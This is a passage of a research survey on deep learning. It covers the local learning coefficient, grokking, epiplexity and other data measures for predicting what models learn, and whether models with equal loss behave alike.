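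The formulas, fitted on primes up to 139, predicted that no size of network would grok in every run beyond a prime of about 168. The trend was right, but the cut-off was only approximate. Some sizes still grokked in every run at 173, 181 and 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different weights can give the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it around a set of weights that minimises the loss locally. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks,

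V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity.

Take a single weight w with a loss of w². The loss is within ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. Now take two weights, each between −1 and 1, with a loss of w₁²w₂². The loss is within ε when the product w₁w₂ lies between −√ε and √ε. That region is a cross along the two axes, with area

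4 ε^(1/2) (1 + ½ ln 1/ε)

So λ is again 1/2, but the extra logarithm makes the multiplicity 2. The table gives the share of weights between −1 and 1 that meet each of two tolerances.

| Loss | λ | m | Share within 0.01 | Share within 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.79% | 0.0079% |
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 33% | 5.6% |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 32% | 10% |

When m is 1, halving a small tolerance adds about λ bits to the description of the weights. The LLC therefore measures how fast the number of bits needed to specify working weights grows as the tolerance shrinks, rather than the number itself.

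If the loss curves upwards like a bowl in every direction, a model with d weights has an LLC of d/2, so the LLC depends only on the number of weights. Networks usually have a lower LLC because many changes to their weights don't affect the loss. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the right answer is always 0. Its loss is proportional to w₁²w₂², so if either weight is 0, the other can take any value without changing the loss. Together, the two weights have an LLC of 1/2, the same as a single weight with a bowl-shaped loss.

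Nobody can measure V(ε) directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead start a random walk at the trained weights, with a pull towards lower loss and another back to the starting point. They estimate the LLC from how much the loss rises on average:

λ ≈ (n / ln n) × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start)

where n is the number of training examples. With a million examples, an average rise of 0.01 gives an LLC of about 724. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights whose layers only multiply and add, for which theory gives the true value. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* proposes a related approach: the 2025 paper estimates the volume itself, which takes fewer samples and doesn't require the network to be at a minimum.

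The estimator can fail even in simple cases. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) got estimates for polynomials that were below the theoretical values. A likelier cause than the one Lakkapragada gives is that high powers of numbers below 1 are tiny, so changing their coefficients barely affects the loss. Lakkapragada's explanation is that different polynomials can agree on the short interval of inputs used, but two polynomials that agree on a whole interval are identical.

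Lau and colleagues also trained image classifiers with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries over part of each update into the next) gave lower LLC estimates and higher accuracy on new images, even though most of the networks had almost no training loss. LLC estimates therefore helped distinguish networks with similar training loss. But the settings could have improved accuracy by some means other than lowering the LLC, and LLC estimates can also mislead when training settings change.

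### Why the LLC might mark changes in structure

Singular learning theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which assigns probabilities to all possible weights and updates them as data arrive. Nearly all the probability ends up in the region of weights with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

where L is the region's lowest loss per example. The first term is the cost of encoding the data and the second is the cost of specifying the weights. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove that a two-part code exists with nearly the same cost for the weights.

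Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 50. A has the lower free energy with 10,000 examples (5,092 against 5,361 for B), but B has the lower free energy with 100,000 (49,576 against 50,115 for A). The learner switches from A to B at about 43,000 examples, and its LLC jumps from 10 to 50. If the two solutions work in different ways, the jump marks a change in how the learner makes its predictions.

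Ordinary training instead follows one set of weights and often reuses the same data. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, describe the connection as an analogy. They cite earlier experiments in which very small networks went through sudden changes under both kinds of learning, with matching jumps in the LLC.

### The LLC and compressibility

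Urdshals and colleagues tested the link between the LLC and description length on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded each model's weights to evenly spaced values and looked for the fewest values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Under their theory, the bits needed per weight for a fixed rise in loss should increase linearly with the LLC.

The results closely fitted a straight line (R² = 0.98) across a wide range of checkpoints from each training run. This supports the theory, which gave reason to expect a linear relationship. The fit is also a useful check on LLC estimates for large models, where the true LLC is unknown.

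However, Urdshals and colleagues left some copies out of the fits, and a rise of 0.5 is large for a theory about very small tolerances. The LLC also rose steadily during training, so anything else that rose steadily would have correlated with the number of values needed. Comparing models trained for equally long on different data would be a stronger test. Withstanding rounding is also only one aspect of behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the LLC can predict a model's skills or its answers to unfamiliar questions.

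### Stages of training

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC in a language model with 3 million weights. They divided its training into five stages at the points where the LLC briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model that matched the stages. The model learned which tokens tend to follow which in the first stage, and common longer phrases in the second. In the third and fourth, it built induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again.

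Similar stages appeared in a small network that learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. Repeating the training from different random starting points also gave similar stages. In the line-fitting network, measures of curvature did not show the boundaries between stages clearly, so the LLC provided information that they did not.

But the researchers chose the boundaries from the finished curve and then searched many measurements for matching changes, so some matches may be due to chance. The match with induction heads is more convincing because other researchers had already described them. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the evidence for the LLC "largely retrospective" and say that nobody has yet shown it can predict a transition in advance.

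### The LLC during grokking

Grokking is a good test because training loss and training accuracy barely change while performance on new examples improves. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 53, from 100 random starting points. The LLC, estimated from the training data alone, on average rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new sums rose sharply. We would expect this if the networks moved from a complicated solution that memorises to a simpler one that generalises. A measure of curvature peaked and fell at about the same time, and diverged from the LLC only after the networks had learned the rule.

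Cullen and colleagues also derived a formula for the LLC of a typical network that has learned the rule:

λ = ½K(3p − 1)

where K is the number of neurons in the middle layer. It predicts that the final LLC will grow in a straight line with both p and K, and their experiments confirmed both. Earlier work had already found the straight line for p, so the result for K is the more interesting one. It also reveals a limitation. Wide and narrow networks all learned the rule, yet the wide ones had much higher LLCs, so the LLC can't be compared across widths as a sign of how well a network generalises.

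The formulas also don't explain why the LLC falls. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, this formula gives 80,896, while the one for a memorising network gives at most 27,136. These values aren't comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the second. The evidence that the LLC falls therefore comes from the experiments.

Lakkapragada tried to use the theory to predict how long grokking would take, hypothesizing that the time depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained on the same kind of addition, 168 grokked. Their grokking times trended in the expected direction, but the fit was poor. In another kind of small network, even the direction of the trend depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions. Both tests also used the free energy after the transition, so even a good fit would not have shown that the theory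 could predict the time in advance.

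## Do measures on training data predict what models learn from it?

A measure on training data would be most useful if developers could use it to predict, before training, which dataset a model will learn more from. Researchers can test this by ranking several datasets by the measure, training an identical model on each, and checking whether the models' performance gives the same ranking. They have only recently begun to do this, mostly with small models or a handful of datasets.

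### A measure that ranks two datasets the wrong way round

In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Hongmin Li built two datasets to make the rankings disagree. In each 64-token sequence, the first 58 tokens are background, made from nested templates with repeated chunks. The last six contain a puzzle, which gives two tokens and then an answer for whether both belong to the same hidden group. Dataset A has a very regular background, but only 10% of its puzzles follow the rule and the rest have random answers. Dataset B has a much less regular background, but 95% of its puzzles follow the rule.

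Li trained a four-layer transformer (a small version of the usual language-model design) on each dataset, froze its weights, and trained a probe to answer the puzzles from its activations. The test puzzles had altered backgrounds, so they tested out-of-distribution performance. The competing ranking came from a "proxy" for how much structure the network had learned. Li repeated everything with three random seeds.

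| Run | A's lead on the proxy | B's lead in OOD accuracy (points) | B's lead using only rule-following puzzles (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 24.9 | 26.9 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 47.4 | 48.4 |

The proxy preferred A every time, while accuracy clearly preferred B in two runs and was nearly tied in the other.

Part of B's lead may come from the probe. Nine tenths of the answers A's probe trained on were random, which would hurt its performance whatever the network had learned. The last column removes the random answers, but this leaves A's probe with about 5,000 puzzles to train on, compared with about 47,500 for B's.

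Li ran two follow-up experiments. When both datasets had the same share of rule-following puzzles, A kept its lead on the proxy and B's average lead in accuracy shrank to 0.6 points, as expected. But when both had the same background and only the puzzles differed, B's lead was just 1.6 points. Having more relevant examples therefore wasn't enough to produce B's advantage. Its lighter background must have mattered too, perhaps by making the rule easier to learn.

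The experiment was partly a response to epiplexity, but it didn't measure epiplexity. The proxy was

−(lowest validation loss) − 0.000001 × log(number of parameters)

Both networks were the same size, so the second term cancels and the proxy gives the better score to the dataset with the lower loss. Under Finzi and colleagues' definitions, loss corresponds to time-bounded entropy, the unpredictable part of the data, and not to epiplexity, the learnable part. A file of alternating letters would get the best possible score on Li's proxy, yet it has almost no epiplexity. Dataset A could therefore have more or less epiplexity than B.

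Li's general argument applies to epiplexity. Adding patterns that take a long time to learn but have nothing to do with the task would raise a dataset's epiplexity without improving performance. Finzi and colleagues accept that this can happen. But a constructed example can't show how often real datasets differ in this way, which is what matters in practice.

### Epiplexity across 26 synthetic datasets

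The best evidence that epiplexity predicts later learning comes from *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026). The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic language model, to improve programs that generate training data. The programs produce strings of letters, digits and brackets, and a filter rejects English words. After each rewrite, the researchers trained a small transformer on the program's output, fine-tuned it on real data, and kept the rewrite only if the resulting perplexity was no higher than the lowest so far. Each search had ten rounds.

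They then estimated the epiplexity of each of 26 programs' data from the loss curve of a fresh network. To compare the programs fairly, they trained new networks on each program's output for the same length of time, fine-tuned them on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity on new articles. The table gives averages for the main groups.

| Source of the synthetic data | Programs | Epiplexity | Final loss on the synthetic data | Later perplexity on Wikipedia |
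|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published procedural generators | 1 | 843 | 0.859 | 5.69 |
| Hand-written program | 1 | 1,115 | 0.986 | 5.47 |
| Random edits of Claude's first program | 3 | 1,380 | 0.974 | 5.47 |
| Claude's first program | 3 | 1,427 | 0.981 | 5.46 |
| Search, after round 5 | 3 | 1,579 | 0.990 | 5.30 |
| Search, final program | 3 | 1,505 | 0.943 | 5.28 |

Networks that had no synthetic training reached 5.60. Across all 26 programs, including 12 from searches on puzzles, higher epiplexity went with lower perplexity on Wikipedia (rank correlation −0.64), while final loss had a correlation of only −0.08. The procedural generators had the lowest final loss but the worst later perplexity, the same kind of failure that Li found for loss.

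The search never used epiplexity to choose programs, so the procedure did not force the correlation. But the 26 programs are far from independent. All but two came from Claude or from random edits of Claude's work, and programs from the same search share many of their rules. Rewrites also tended to add new kinds of strings, and more varied data could raise epiplexity and improve later learning for separate reasons.

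Within a single search, epiplexity predicted performance poorly. In two of the three Wikipedia searches, the program from round 5 had more epiplexity than the final one, although the final programs did slightly better on average (a perplexity of 5.28, compared with 5.30). Such a small difference makes this a hard test, but a developer choosing between two reasonable datasets will often face one that small.

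### Choosing data by epiplexity

Su and colleagues tested epiplexity on real text by training a separate model with 124 million parameters on each of the five largest sources in the Pile, a public collection of training text. The sources were scientific papers from arXiv, code from GitHub, medical papers from PubMed, Wikipedia and general web pages. Epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with the models' average scores on seven benchmarks, while the overall size of the trained weights had a correlation of 0.01.

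With only five points, though, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 0.99 for that correlation. The scores could also be explained by how closely the training data resembles the benchmarks, since most of the benchmarks consist of questions about everyday situations or school science in ordinary English, which is closer to web pages than to code or medical papers.

They then used epiplexity to choose data during training. Their method fits a curve to the loss on each source. In the simplest version, after n tokens from a source,

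L(n) = ε + βn^(−α)

where ε is the level the loss would eventually reach. The area under this curve grows by α(L − ε) for each further token, so a source is worth more when its loss has further to fall and falls quickly. Suppose one source has an α of 0.3 and is 1.0 above its floor, while another has an α of 0.1 and is 1.5 above its floor. The expected gains are 0.30 and 0.15. The method samples sources in proportion to the exponential of the gain, so it would take 54% of its data from the first source and 46% from the second. The full version also allows for training on one source to lower the loss on another.

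Su and colleagues compared this method with sampling sources in proportion to their size and with the older Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO) method. They used 30 sources and ten benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy over three runs, with the standard deviation.

| Method | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 38.7% ± 0.5 | 42.2% ± 0.2 |
| ADO | 39.4% ± 0.2 | 42.8% ± 0.2 |
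| Epiplexity-guided | 39.5% ± 0.3 | 43.3% ± 0.1 |

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the data to increase epiplexity and scores rose by about 1 point. But ADO alone produced most of that rise, and changing the mixture of text also changes its topics. The researchers started with the Pile but dropped it for this comparison because training only on its web pages beat ADO. On the Pile, choosing the right kind of text mattered more than tracking what the model was still learning.

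Su and colleagues also rewarded a text generator for increasing a second model's epiplexity. Without any synthetic text, the second model averaged 73.9 on a set of language-understanding tasks. It averaged 76.7 with text from the rewarded generator, but text from an untrained copy of the generator gave 76.0. Rewarding the generator for predictable text instead gave 75.9, even though nearly half of the four-token sequences in that text were repetitions. The researchers acknowledge that the differences between generators are small compared with the variation between runs.

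### Learning from data with no linguistic content

Strings of brackets and digits help even though they have no obvious connection to Wikipedia, and larger experiments have found the same thing. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models with up to 1.3 billion parameters benefited from training first on abstract data from formal languages and simple algorithms. Even when this made up only 0.1–0.3% of the training data, the models reached the same loss with 55% of the usual amount of text, 67% of the code or 86% of the informal mathematics.

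In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models first on 164 million tokens of grid sequences, then on ordinary text. Each grid has 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states, and a small neural network with random weights sets each cell's next state from the cell and its neighbours. Each sequence uses a new random network, so the language model has to work out the rule from the earlier grids to predict the later ones. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, ended with a perplexity about 6% lower than without the grids. Starting with the grids also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

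Lee and colleagues found that training on the grids helped more than setting the starting weights to imitate the simple statistics of trained ones. This suggests that the grids did more than give the weights a more suitable range of starting values. Resetting the attention layers, which let a model use earlier tokens, removed more of the benefit than resetting any other part. The model had probably learned general ways of finding and applying patterns in its context.

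The grids changed how well models later learned English, even though they make no statements and so have no content by Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure. This is a problem for the view that data are useful only for what they mean. The models still had to learn facts from the text, because the grids contain none.

The results also suggest that useful structure is often general. When Gu and colleagues hid the target task from Claude during a search for programs to help with a block-stacking puzzle, the resulting programs led to about as many solved puzzles as when Claude knew the task (19.6%, against 21.6%). Programs optimised for that puzzle also helped with Wikipedia as much as programs optimised for Wikipedia. This favours a measure that ignores the task. However, synthetic training mostly made later learning faster. Averaged over four text and code datasets, the lead in perplexity of networks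 with synthetic training over those without it fell from 1.69 after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning to 0.31 after 20,000.

More complex training data isn't always better. Lee and colleagues sorted their grid sequences by how far the compressor gzip could shrink them. The best sequences for web text shrank to no less than about half their original size, while the best for code shrank to 30–40%. Web text itself shrinks to 60–70% and code to 32%, so the best synthetic data were roughly as compressible as the target. Lee and colleagues suggest matching the two, which is plausible but rests on very few targets. A measure of compressibility that ignored the target couldn't have ranked the grid sequences correctly for both web text and code.

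### Measures that look at the target task

If the task is known in advance, a much cruder measure can do well. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared the words in a benchmark with the words in a corpus. Let Q(w) be the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) the share of the corpus's words. Their score is

−Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

This measure is the cross-entropy of the benchmark under a model that uses only the frequency of each word in the corpus. A low score means that the benchmark's words are common in the corpus. Computing it requires counting words but not training a model.

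One study trained models with 3.4 billion parameters on three web corpora. On all eight benchmarks plotted for these models, corpora with lower cross-entropy gave higher accuracy. The corpus that did best on school science questions did worse than an older corpus on questions about everyday events, so overall quality would not explain the pattern. But the corpora also differ in style and subject, and each benchmark compares only three of them.

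In a stronger test, Kim and colleagues ranked the documents in a single corpus by how much each one brought the corpus's word frequencies closer to those of seven benchmarks. They then trained models on equal amounts of text from the top 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of documents. Scores on the seven benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit the cross-entropy fell, and the correlation between score and cross-entropy was −0.997 across the five selections. Scores on four other benchmarks showed no such trend, as one would expect if resemblance to the task caused the gain.

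Copied benchmark questions explain little of the effect. Retraining without the documents that overlapped with the benchmarks still gave an effect of 3.4 points, compared with 4.1 originally. A more serious concern is that documents with the same words tend to cover the same topics, so the models may have benefited from the topics rather than the words. Familiar wording could also raise a score without improving understanding, because benchmarks usually count the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer.

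The measure ignores word order, so shuffling all the words in a corpus would leave its score unchanged. A model trained on the shuffled text, however, would not learn to write sentences. As one might expect, the score failed to rank corpora correctly on tests of grammar. It also failed on arithmetic and on questions in languages other than English. The cellular automata would get no credit under this measure, because they share no words with any benchmark.

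Measuring word overlap requires a known target, while the main appeal of epiplexity is that it might help when nobody knows what the model will have to do. The two measures could also explain some of the same results. It would be easy to compute word overlap for the five Pile sources and check whether epiplexity still predicts anything after controlling for overlap.

### Entropy and memorisation

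Models also memorise some of their training data word for word. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, looked for a property of the text that predicts this. They gave open models the first 100 tokens of 150-token passages from the models' training data and compared each continuation with the actual last 50 tokens. Their score is the number of single-token changes needed to turn one into the other, so it is 0 for perfect recall and close to 50 if the model gets nothing right.

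For single passages, the entropy of the tokens in the real continuation correlated with this score at only about 0.6. The researchers then pooled all the passages with the same score and computed one entropy for each pool. This raised the correlation to 0.97 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.95 for one with 7 billion. Models reproduced the low-entropy pools best.

The second figure is much less impressive than it looks, because pooling averages away the differences between passages that someone would need to predict. The pools are also defined by the score itself, so forming them requires first running the model and measuring how well it remembers each passage. Huang and colleagues concede that the method can't predict memorisation for individual passages.

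Pool size also matters, because few passages have low scores and a small pool can't have a high entropy. Ten continuations of 50 tokens contain 500 tokens, so their entropy can't exceed log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. When the researchers divided each entropy by the maximum possible for that number of distinct tokens, the correlation reversed direction, to −0.91. A file compressor, which takes some account of word order, gave a correlation of only −0.26 on the pools.

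The 7-billion-parameter model can't have memorised benchmark questions published after its training data, yet the correlation for these questions was 0.97. Entropy apparently tracks how easy a text is to continue, whether or not the model has seen it. The line started at a lower entropy for unseen text, and Huang and colleagues used this difference to guess whether a dataset had been part of a model's training. They were right in eight of ten cases, though they set a separate threshold for each model by trial. Both errors involved unseen text from the same sources as the training data, which is the hardest kind to distinguish from it.

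### What would settle the question

The missing experiment is a direct comparison of the measures. Researchers would choose perhaps 50 varied corpora and fix the test tasks in advance, including some, such as arithmetic or planning, that share few words with the corpora. They would compute each corpus's epiplexity, final loss, compressibility and word overlap with the tasks, then publish their predictions of task scores before training full-sized models. With 50 corpora, a correlation of 0.64 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.44 to 0.78, which is narrow enough to be informative. To succeed, epiplexity would have to predict the scores better than final loss does, and still predict them among corpora with similar word overlap.

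Even then, the corpora would differ in many other ways, so the researchers would also need pairs that differ as little as possible except in epiplexity. They could make such pairs by reordering the data. Finzi and colleagues' two chess datasets, for example, contained the same games and boards in different orders. If the version with more epiplexity usually led to better performance across many such pairs and unrelated tasks, the amount of structure in data would be a guide to what models can learn from it. If the advantage appeared only on tasks that resemble the data, developers would do better to measure that resemblance.

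## Do models with equal loss behave alike?

In the comparisons of datasets, final loss was a poor predictor of what a model would learn later. Loss is a much better predictor when all the models are trained on the same data. Some researchers now believe that loss then determines capability almost completely, so two models with the same loss can do the same things even if their designs are very different. A developer who accepted this could choose between designs by loss alone.

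It isn't obvious that models with equal pretraining loss should behave alike. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which compared language models of several sizes on 12 tasks, points out that pretraining loss averages over every token of every document, while success at a task depends on the loss on that task's answers. Two models could reach the same average by predicting different documents well.

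### One curve for each training set

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested the claim on more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They compared each checkpoint's loss on general text (validation loss) with its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions (test loss). Checkpoints from the same training setup fell close to a curve of the form

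L_test ≈ K (L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test

where E_val and E_test are the lowest losses that models trained on that data could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. They then changed one part of the setup, trained new models from scratch, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve.

Changing the model's size, context length or optimiser settings did not move the curve. Changing the tokenizer moved it slightly, as did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens. Changing the training data moved the curve a lot. The table shows four models with about 420 million parameters, each after about 8 billion tokens of training.

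| Model | Training data | Average validation loss | Average test loss | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 5.27 | 2.14 |
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 5.73 | 2.24 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 6.25 | 5.33 |

The two Llama models have the same average validation loss, but the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, has a much lower test loss than the one trained on C4, a general web corpus. Most of that gap comes from MMLU, a set of exam questions. Switching between Llama and Mamba usually matters less than changing the training data, but not always. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the two FineWeb-Edu models differ by 0.46, almost as much as the two Llama models (0.52). The losses described as equal are therefore only roughly equal, and they match more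 closely on average than on single benchmarks.

Some models released by another group also deviated from the expected curves. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this is because those models use the same weights to read and predict tokens, but didn't test it.

Models with the same test loss can also differ in accuracy. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, its loss on that answer is the same however it divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. But it gets the question right if every wrong answer has a lower probability, and gets it wrong if one of them has 0.4. Mamba's test loss on the harder ARC questions fell along the usual curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance.

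### Choosing a design by its loss

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this result the perplexity–capability correspondence and base a research method on it. They reason that if one design needs less compute than another to reach every loss, it must also need less compute to reach every capability, even if nobody can predict which capabilities come with which loss. Researchers can then compare designs using small models, without forecasting benchmark scores.

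Their example is whether a transformer's normalisation layers (which keep its activations at a manageable scale) should come before or after each block of computation, a question the field took about three years to settle. They trained about 1,500 models with 4 to 134 million parameters and randomly chosen settings. Putting the layers before each block gave lower loss for the same amount of computation, which matches what the field had decided.

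They also checked the assumption by plotting accuracy against loss on several multiple-choice benchmarks, and both designs followed the same trend. This is useful extra evidence because the curves in the earlier study only related one loss to another. But they judged the match from plots, and models this small make visible progress only on easy questions. They don't extend the method to comparisons of training data, where they expect the correspondence to fail.

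### Shared curves can still be unpredictable

A well-known result seems to conflict with this. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough for small models' scores to predict a large model's score. On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse as loss improved, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

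Both results can be true. Suppose scores on a task stay at chance until loss falls to 3.0 and then rise sharply. Nobody could have predicted the rise from the scores of models with a loss above 3.0, but all the models with a loss of 2.9 might still have the same score. Lourie, Cho and colleagues report this kind of pattern. The curves of score against loss had very different shapes for different tasks, and some went up and down, but models of different sizes and designs followed the same curve on each task.

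The irregular tasks make the correspondence less useful. If a task shows no trend, models with equal loss get similar scores only because all models do. If scores fluctuate widely, models with nearly the same loss get different scores, and repeated runs are needed to tell whether the differences are due to chance.

Whether two models have equal loss also depends on the text used to measure it. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on web text, models trained on two different corpora showed the same relationship between loss and score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When they measured loss on computer code, one corpus looked much better than the other.

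### Exceptions with the same training data

The evidence is mixed for mixture-of-experts models, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't test. These models contain many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) reports a tight relationship between pretraining loss and downstream error, regardless of the share of experts left unused. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that this share strongly affected reasoning. Adding experts kept lowering pretraining loss, but beyond a certain size the models got worse at mathematics.

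This is probably the most serious counterexample, because it involves language models, ordinary pretraining and standard benchmarks. One plausible explanation is that extra experts help a model store facts, which lowers its average loss, while performance on mathematics depends more on how much computation the model does per token. If so, the correspondence might hold among models that split their resources between storage and computation in similar ways.

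There are exceptions among ordinary transformers too. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) used artificial text and found that larger models beat smaller ones with the same loss by 2.0% to 6.9% when a linear probe read the answers from their activations. Performance could also change if training continued after the loss had stopped falling.

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step, and then fine-tuned them on various tasks. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with a billion parameters reached a pretraining loss of 2.609. Raising it to 0.3 and 1.0 gave higher losses of 2.621 and 2.706, but both of these models did noticeably better on reasoning problems after fine-tuning.

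Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that weight decay made no difference, but they tried only 0.033 and 0.1 and didn't fine-tune their models, so the two results are compatible. Loss may indicate what a model can do now but not how well it will learn something new. Han and colleagues also found that probes could identify the topic and sentiment of a text more accurately from models with heavier weight decay, which might explain why those models adapted better. Models with lower loss still tended to do better after fine-tuning.

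Performance can even get worse as loss improves within one training run. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes models pretrained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEGs). The models learned to fill in hidden parts of the recordings and were then fine-tuned on 23 tasks, such as identifying stages of sleep. Between the 29th and 49th passes through the data, one model's pretraining loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079, but its average score after fine-tuning also fell, from 59.05% to 57.07%.

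Part of that drop may be luck, because the researchers chose the 29th pass for its high score. But another model also lost about two points, and its scores fell on 16 of the 23 tasks. The most likely explanation is that the loss was measured on data the models had seen dozens of times, so they could lower it by memorising. Language models often see most of their training text only once, and the studies that support the correspondence measured loss on new text. The EEG result is a good reason not to use training loss to decide when to stop training, but weak evidence against the correspondence.

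### One wrong token in a long text

Other objections concern what any average leaves out. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about transformers that read a string of 0s and 1s and then copy it. Suppose a model can copy every opening stretch of some endless string, always giving the correct bit a probability clearly above one half. Then for every long enough stretch, the model copies some other string of the same length wrongly, with almost the same perplexity.

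The proof relies on an earlier theorem, which covers transformers with most of the usual ways of encoding position. If two inputs of the same length end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of their symbols, the model makes nearly the same predictions for both. Suppose we flip one bit in a very long string that the model copies correctly. The predictions hardly change, so the model writes the old bit where the new one should be. (The proof assumes that the model always writes the bit with the higher predicted probability.) Averaging divides the loss from this one bad prediction by the length of the string.

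For example, suppose a model copies 1,000 zeros and gives each zero a probability of 0.999. Its average loss is 0.001 nats per digit (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits). Now change the last 0 to a 1. If the predictions stay the same, the model gives the final 1 a probability of 0.001. The loss on that digit is 6.9 nats, but the average loss rises only to 0.008. With 10,000 digits, the average would be 0.0017.

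Veličković and colleagues saw the same thing in Google's Gemma 3 4B. As the strings got longer, the model's predictions for a string of zeros and for the same string ending in a 1 grew more alike, and the model became much less likely to copy the second string correctly. The results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

The theorem shows that a very low loss on a document doesn't guarantee that the model got the one important token right. It compares two inputs to one model, so it doesn't show that two models with equal loss can behave differently.

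### Accuracy and confidence

Veličković and colleagues also point out that loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. Its average loss is

L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

| Accuracy | Confidence | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
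| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

Of the first two models, the second has the lower loss but makes twice as many mistakes. The first has about the same loss as a model that assigns equal probability to every answer. Its mistakes are rare, but each has a loss of 6.9 nats because the model gives the wrong answer such high confidence. Lowering its confidence to 0.9 would reduce its loss to 0.33, below the second model's, and ranking the two by loss would then match ranking them by accuracy.

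Training to minimize loss penalizes overconfidence, so a model's confidence should roughly match its accuracy on data like its training data, but the two needn't match on unfamiliar data. Veličković and colleagues tested this with a small transformer that learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. They trained it on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, the correlation between loss and score was −0.94, so checkpoints with lower loss reliably scored better. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the checkpoint with the best score had one of the highest losses.

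Transformers are known to have difficulty extending parity to longer strings, so this is an extreme case. But it suggests that loss can rank models wrongly on unfamiliar data even when it is measured on that data.

### Which part of the loss changed

Models with equal loss can also have different strengths. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) shrank Llama-3.1-8B in six ways, either by rounding its weights or by deleting some. They measured each version's perplexity on Wikipedia text and compared its scores on financial tasks with those of the original, whose perplexity was 7.22.

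| Method | What it does | Perplexity | Points lost, classification | Points lost, numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant | Rounds | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ | Rounds | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ | Rounds | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| RTN | Rounds | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT | Deletes | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
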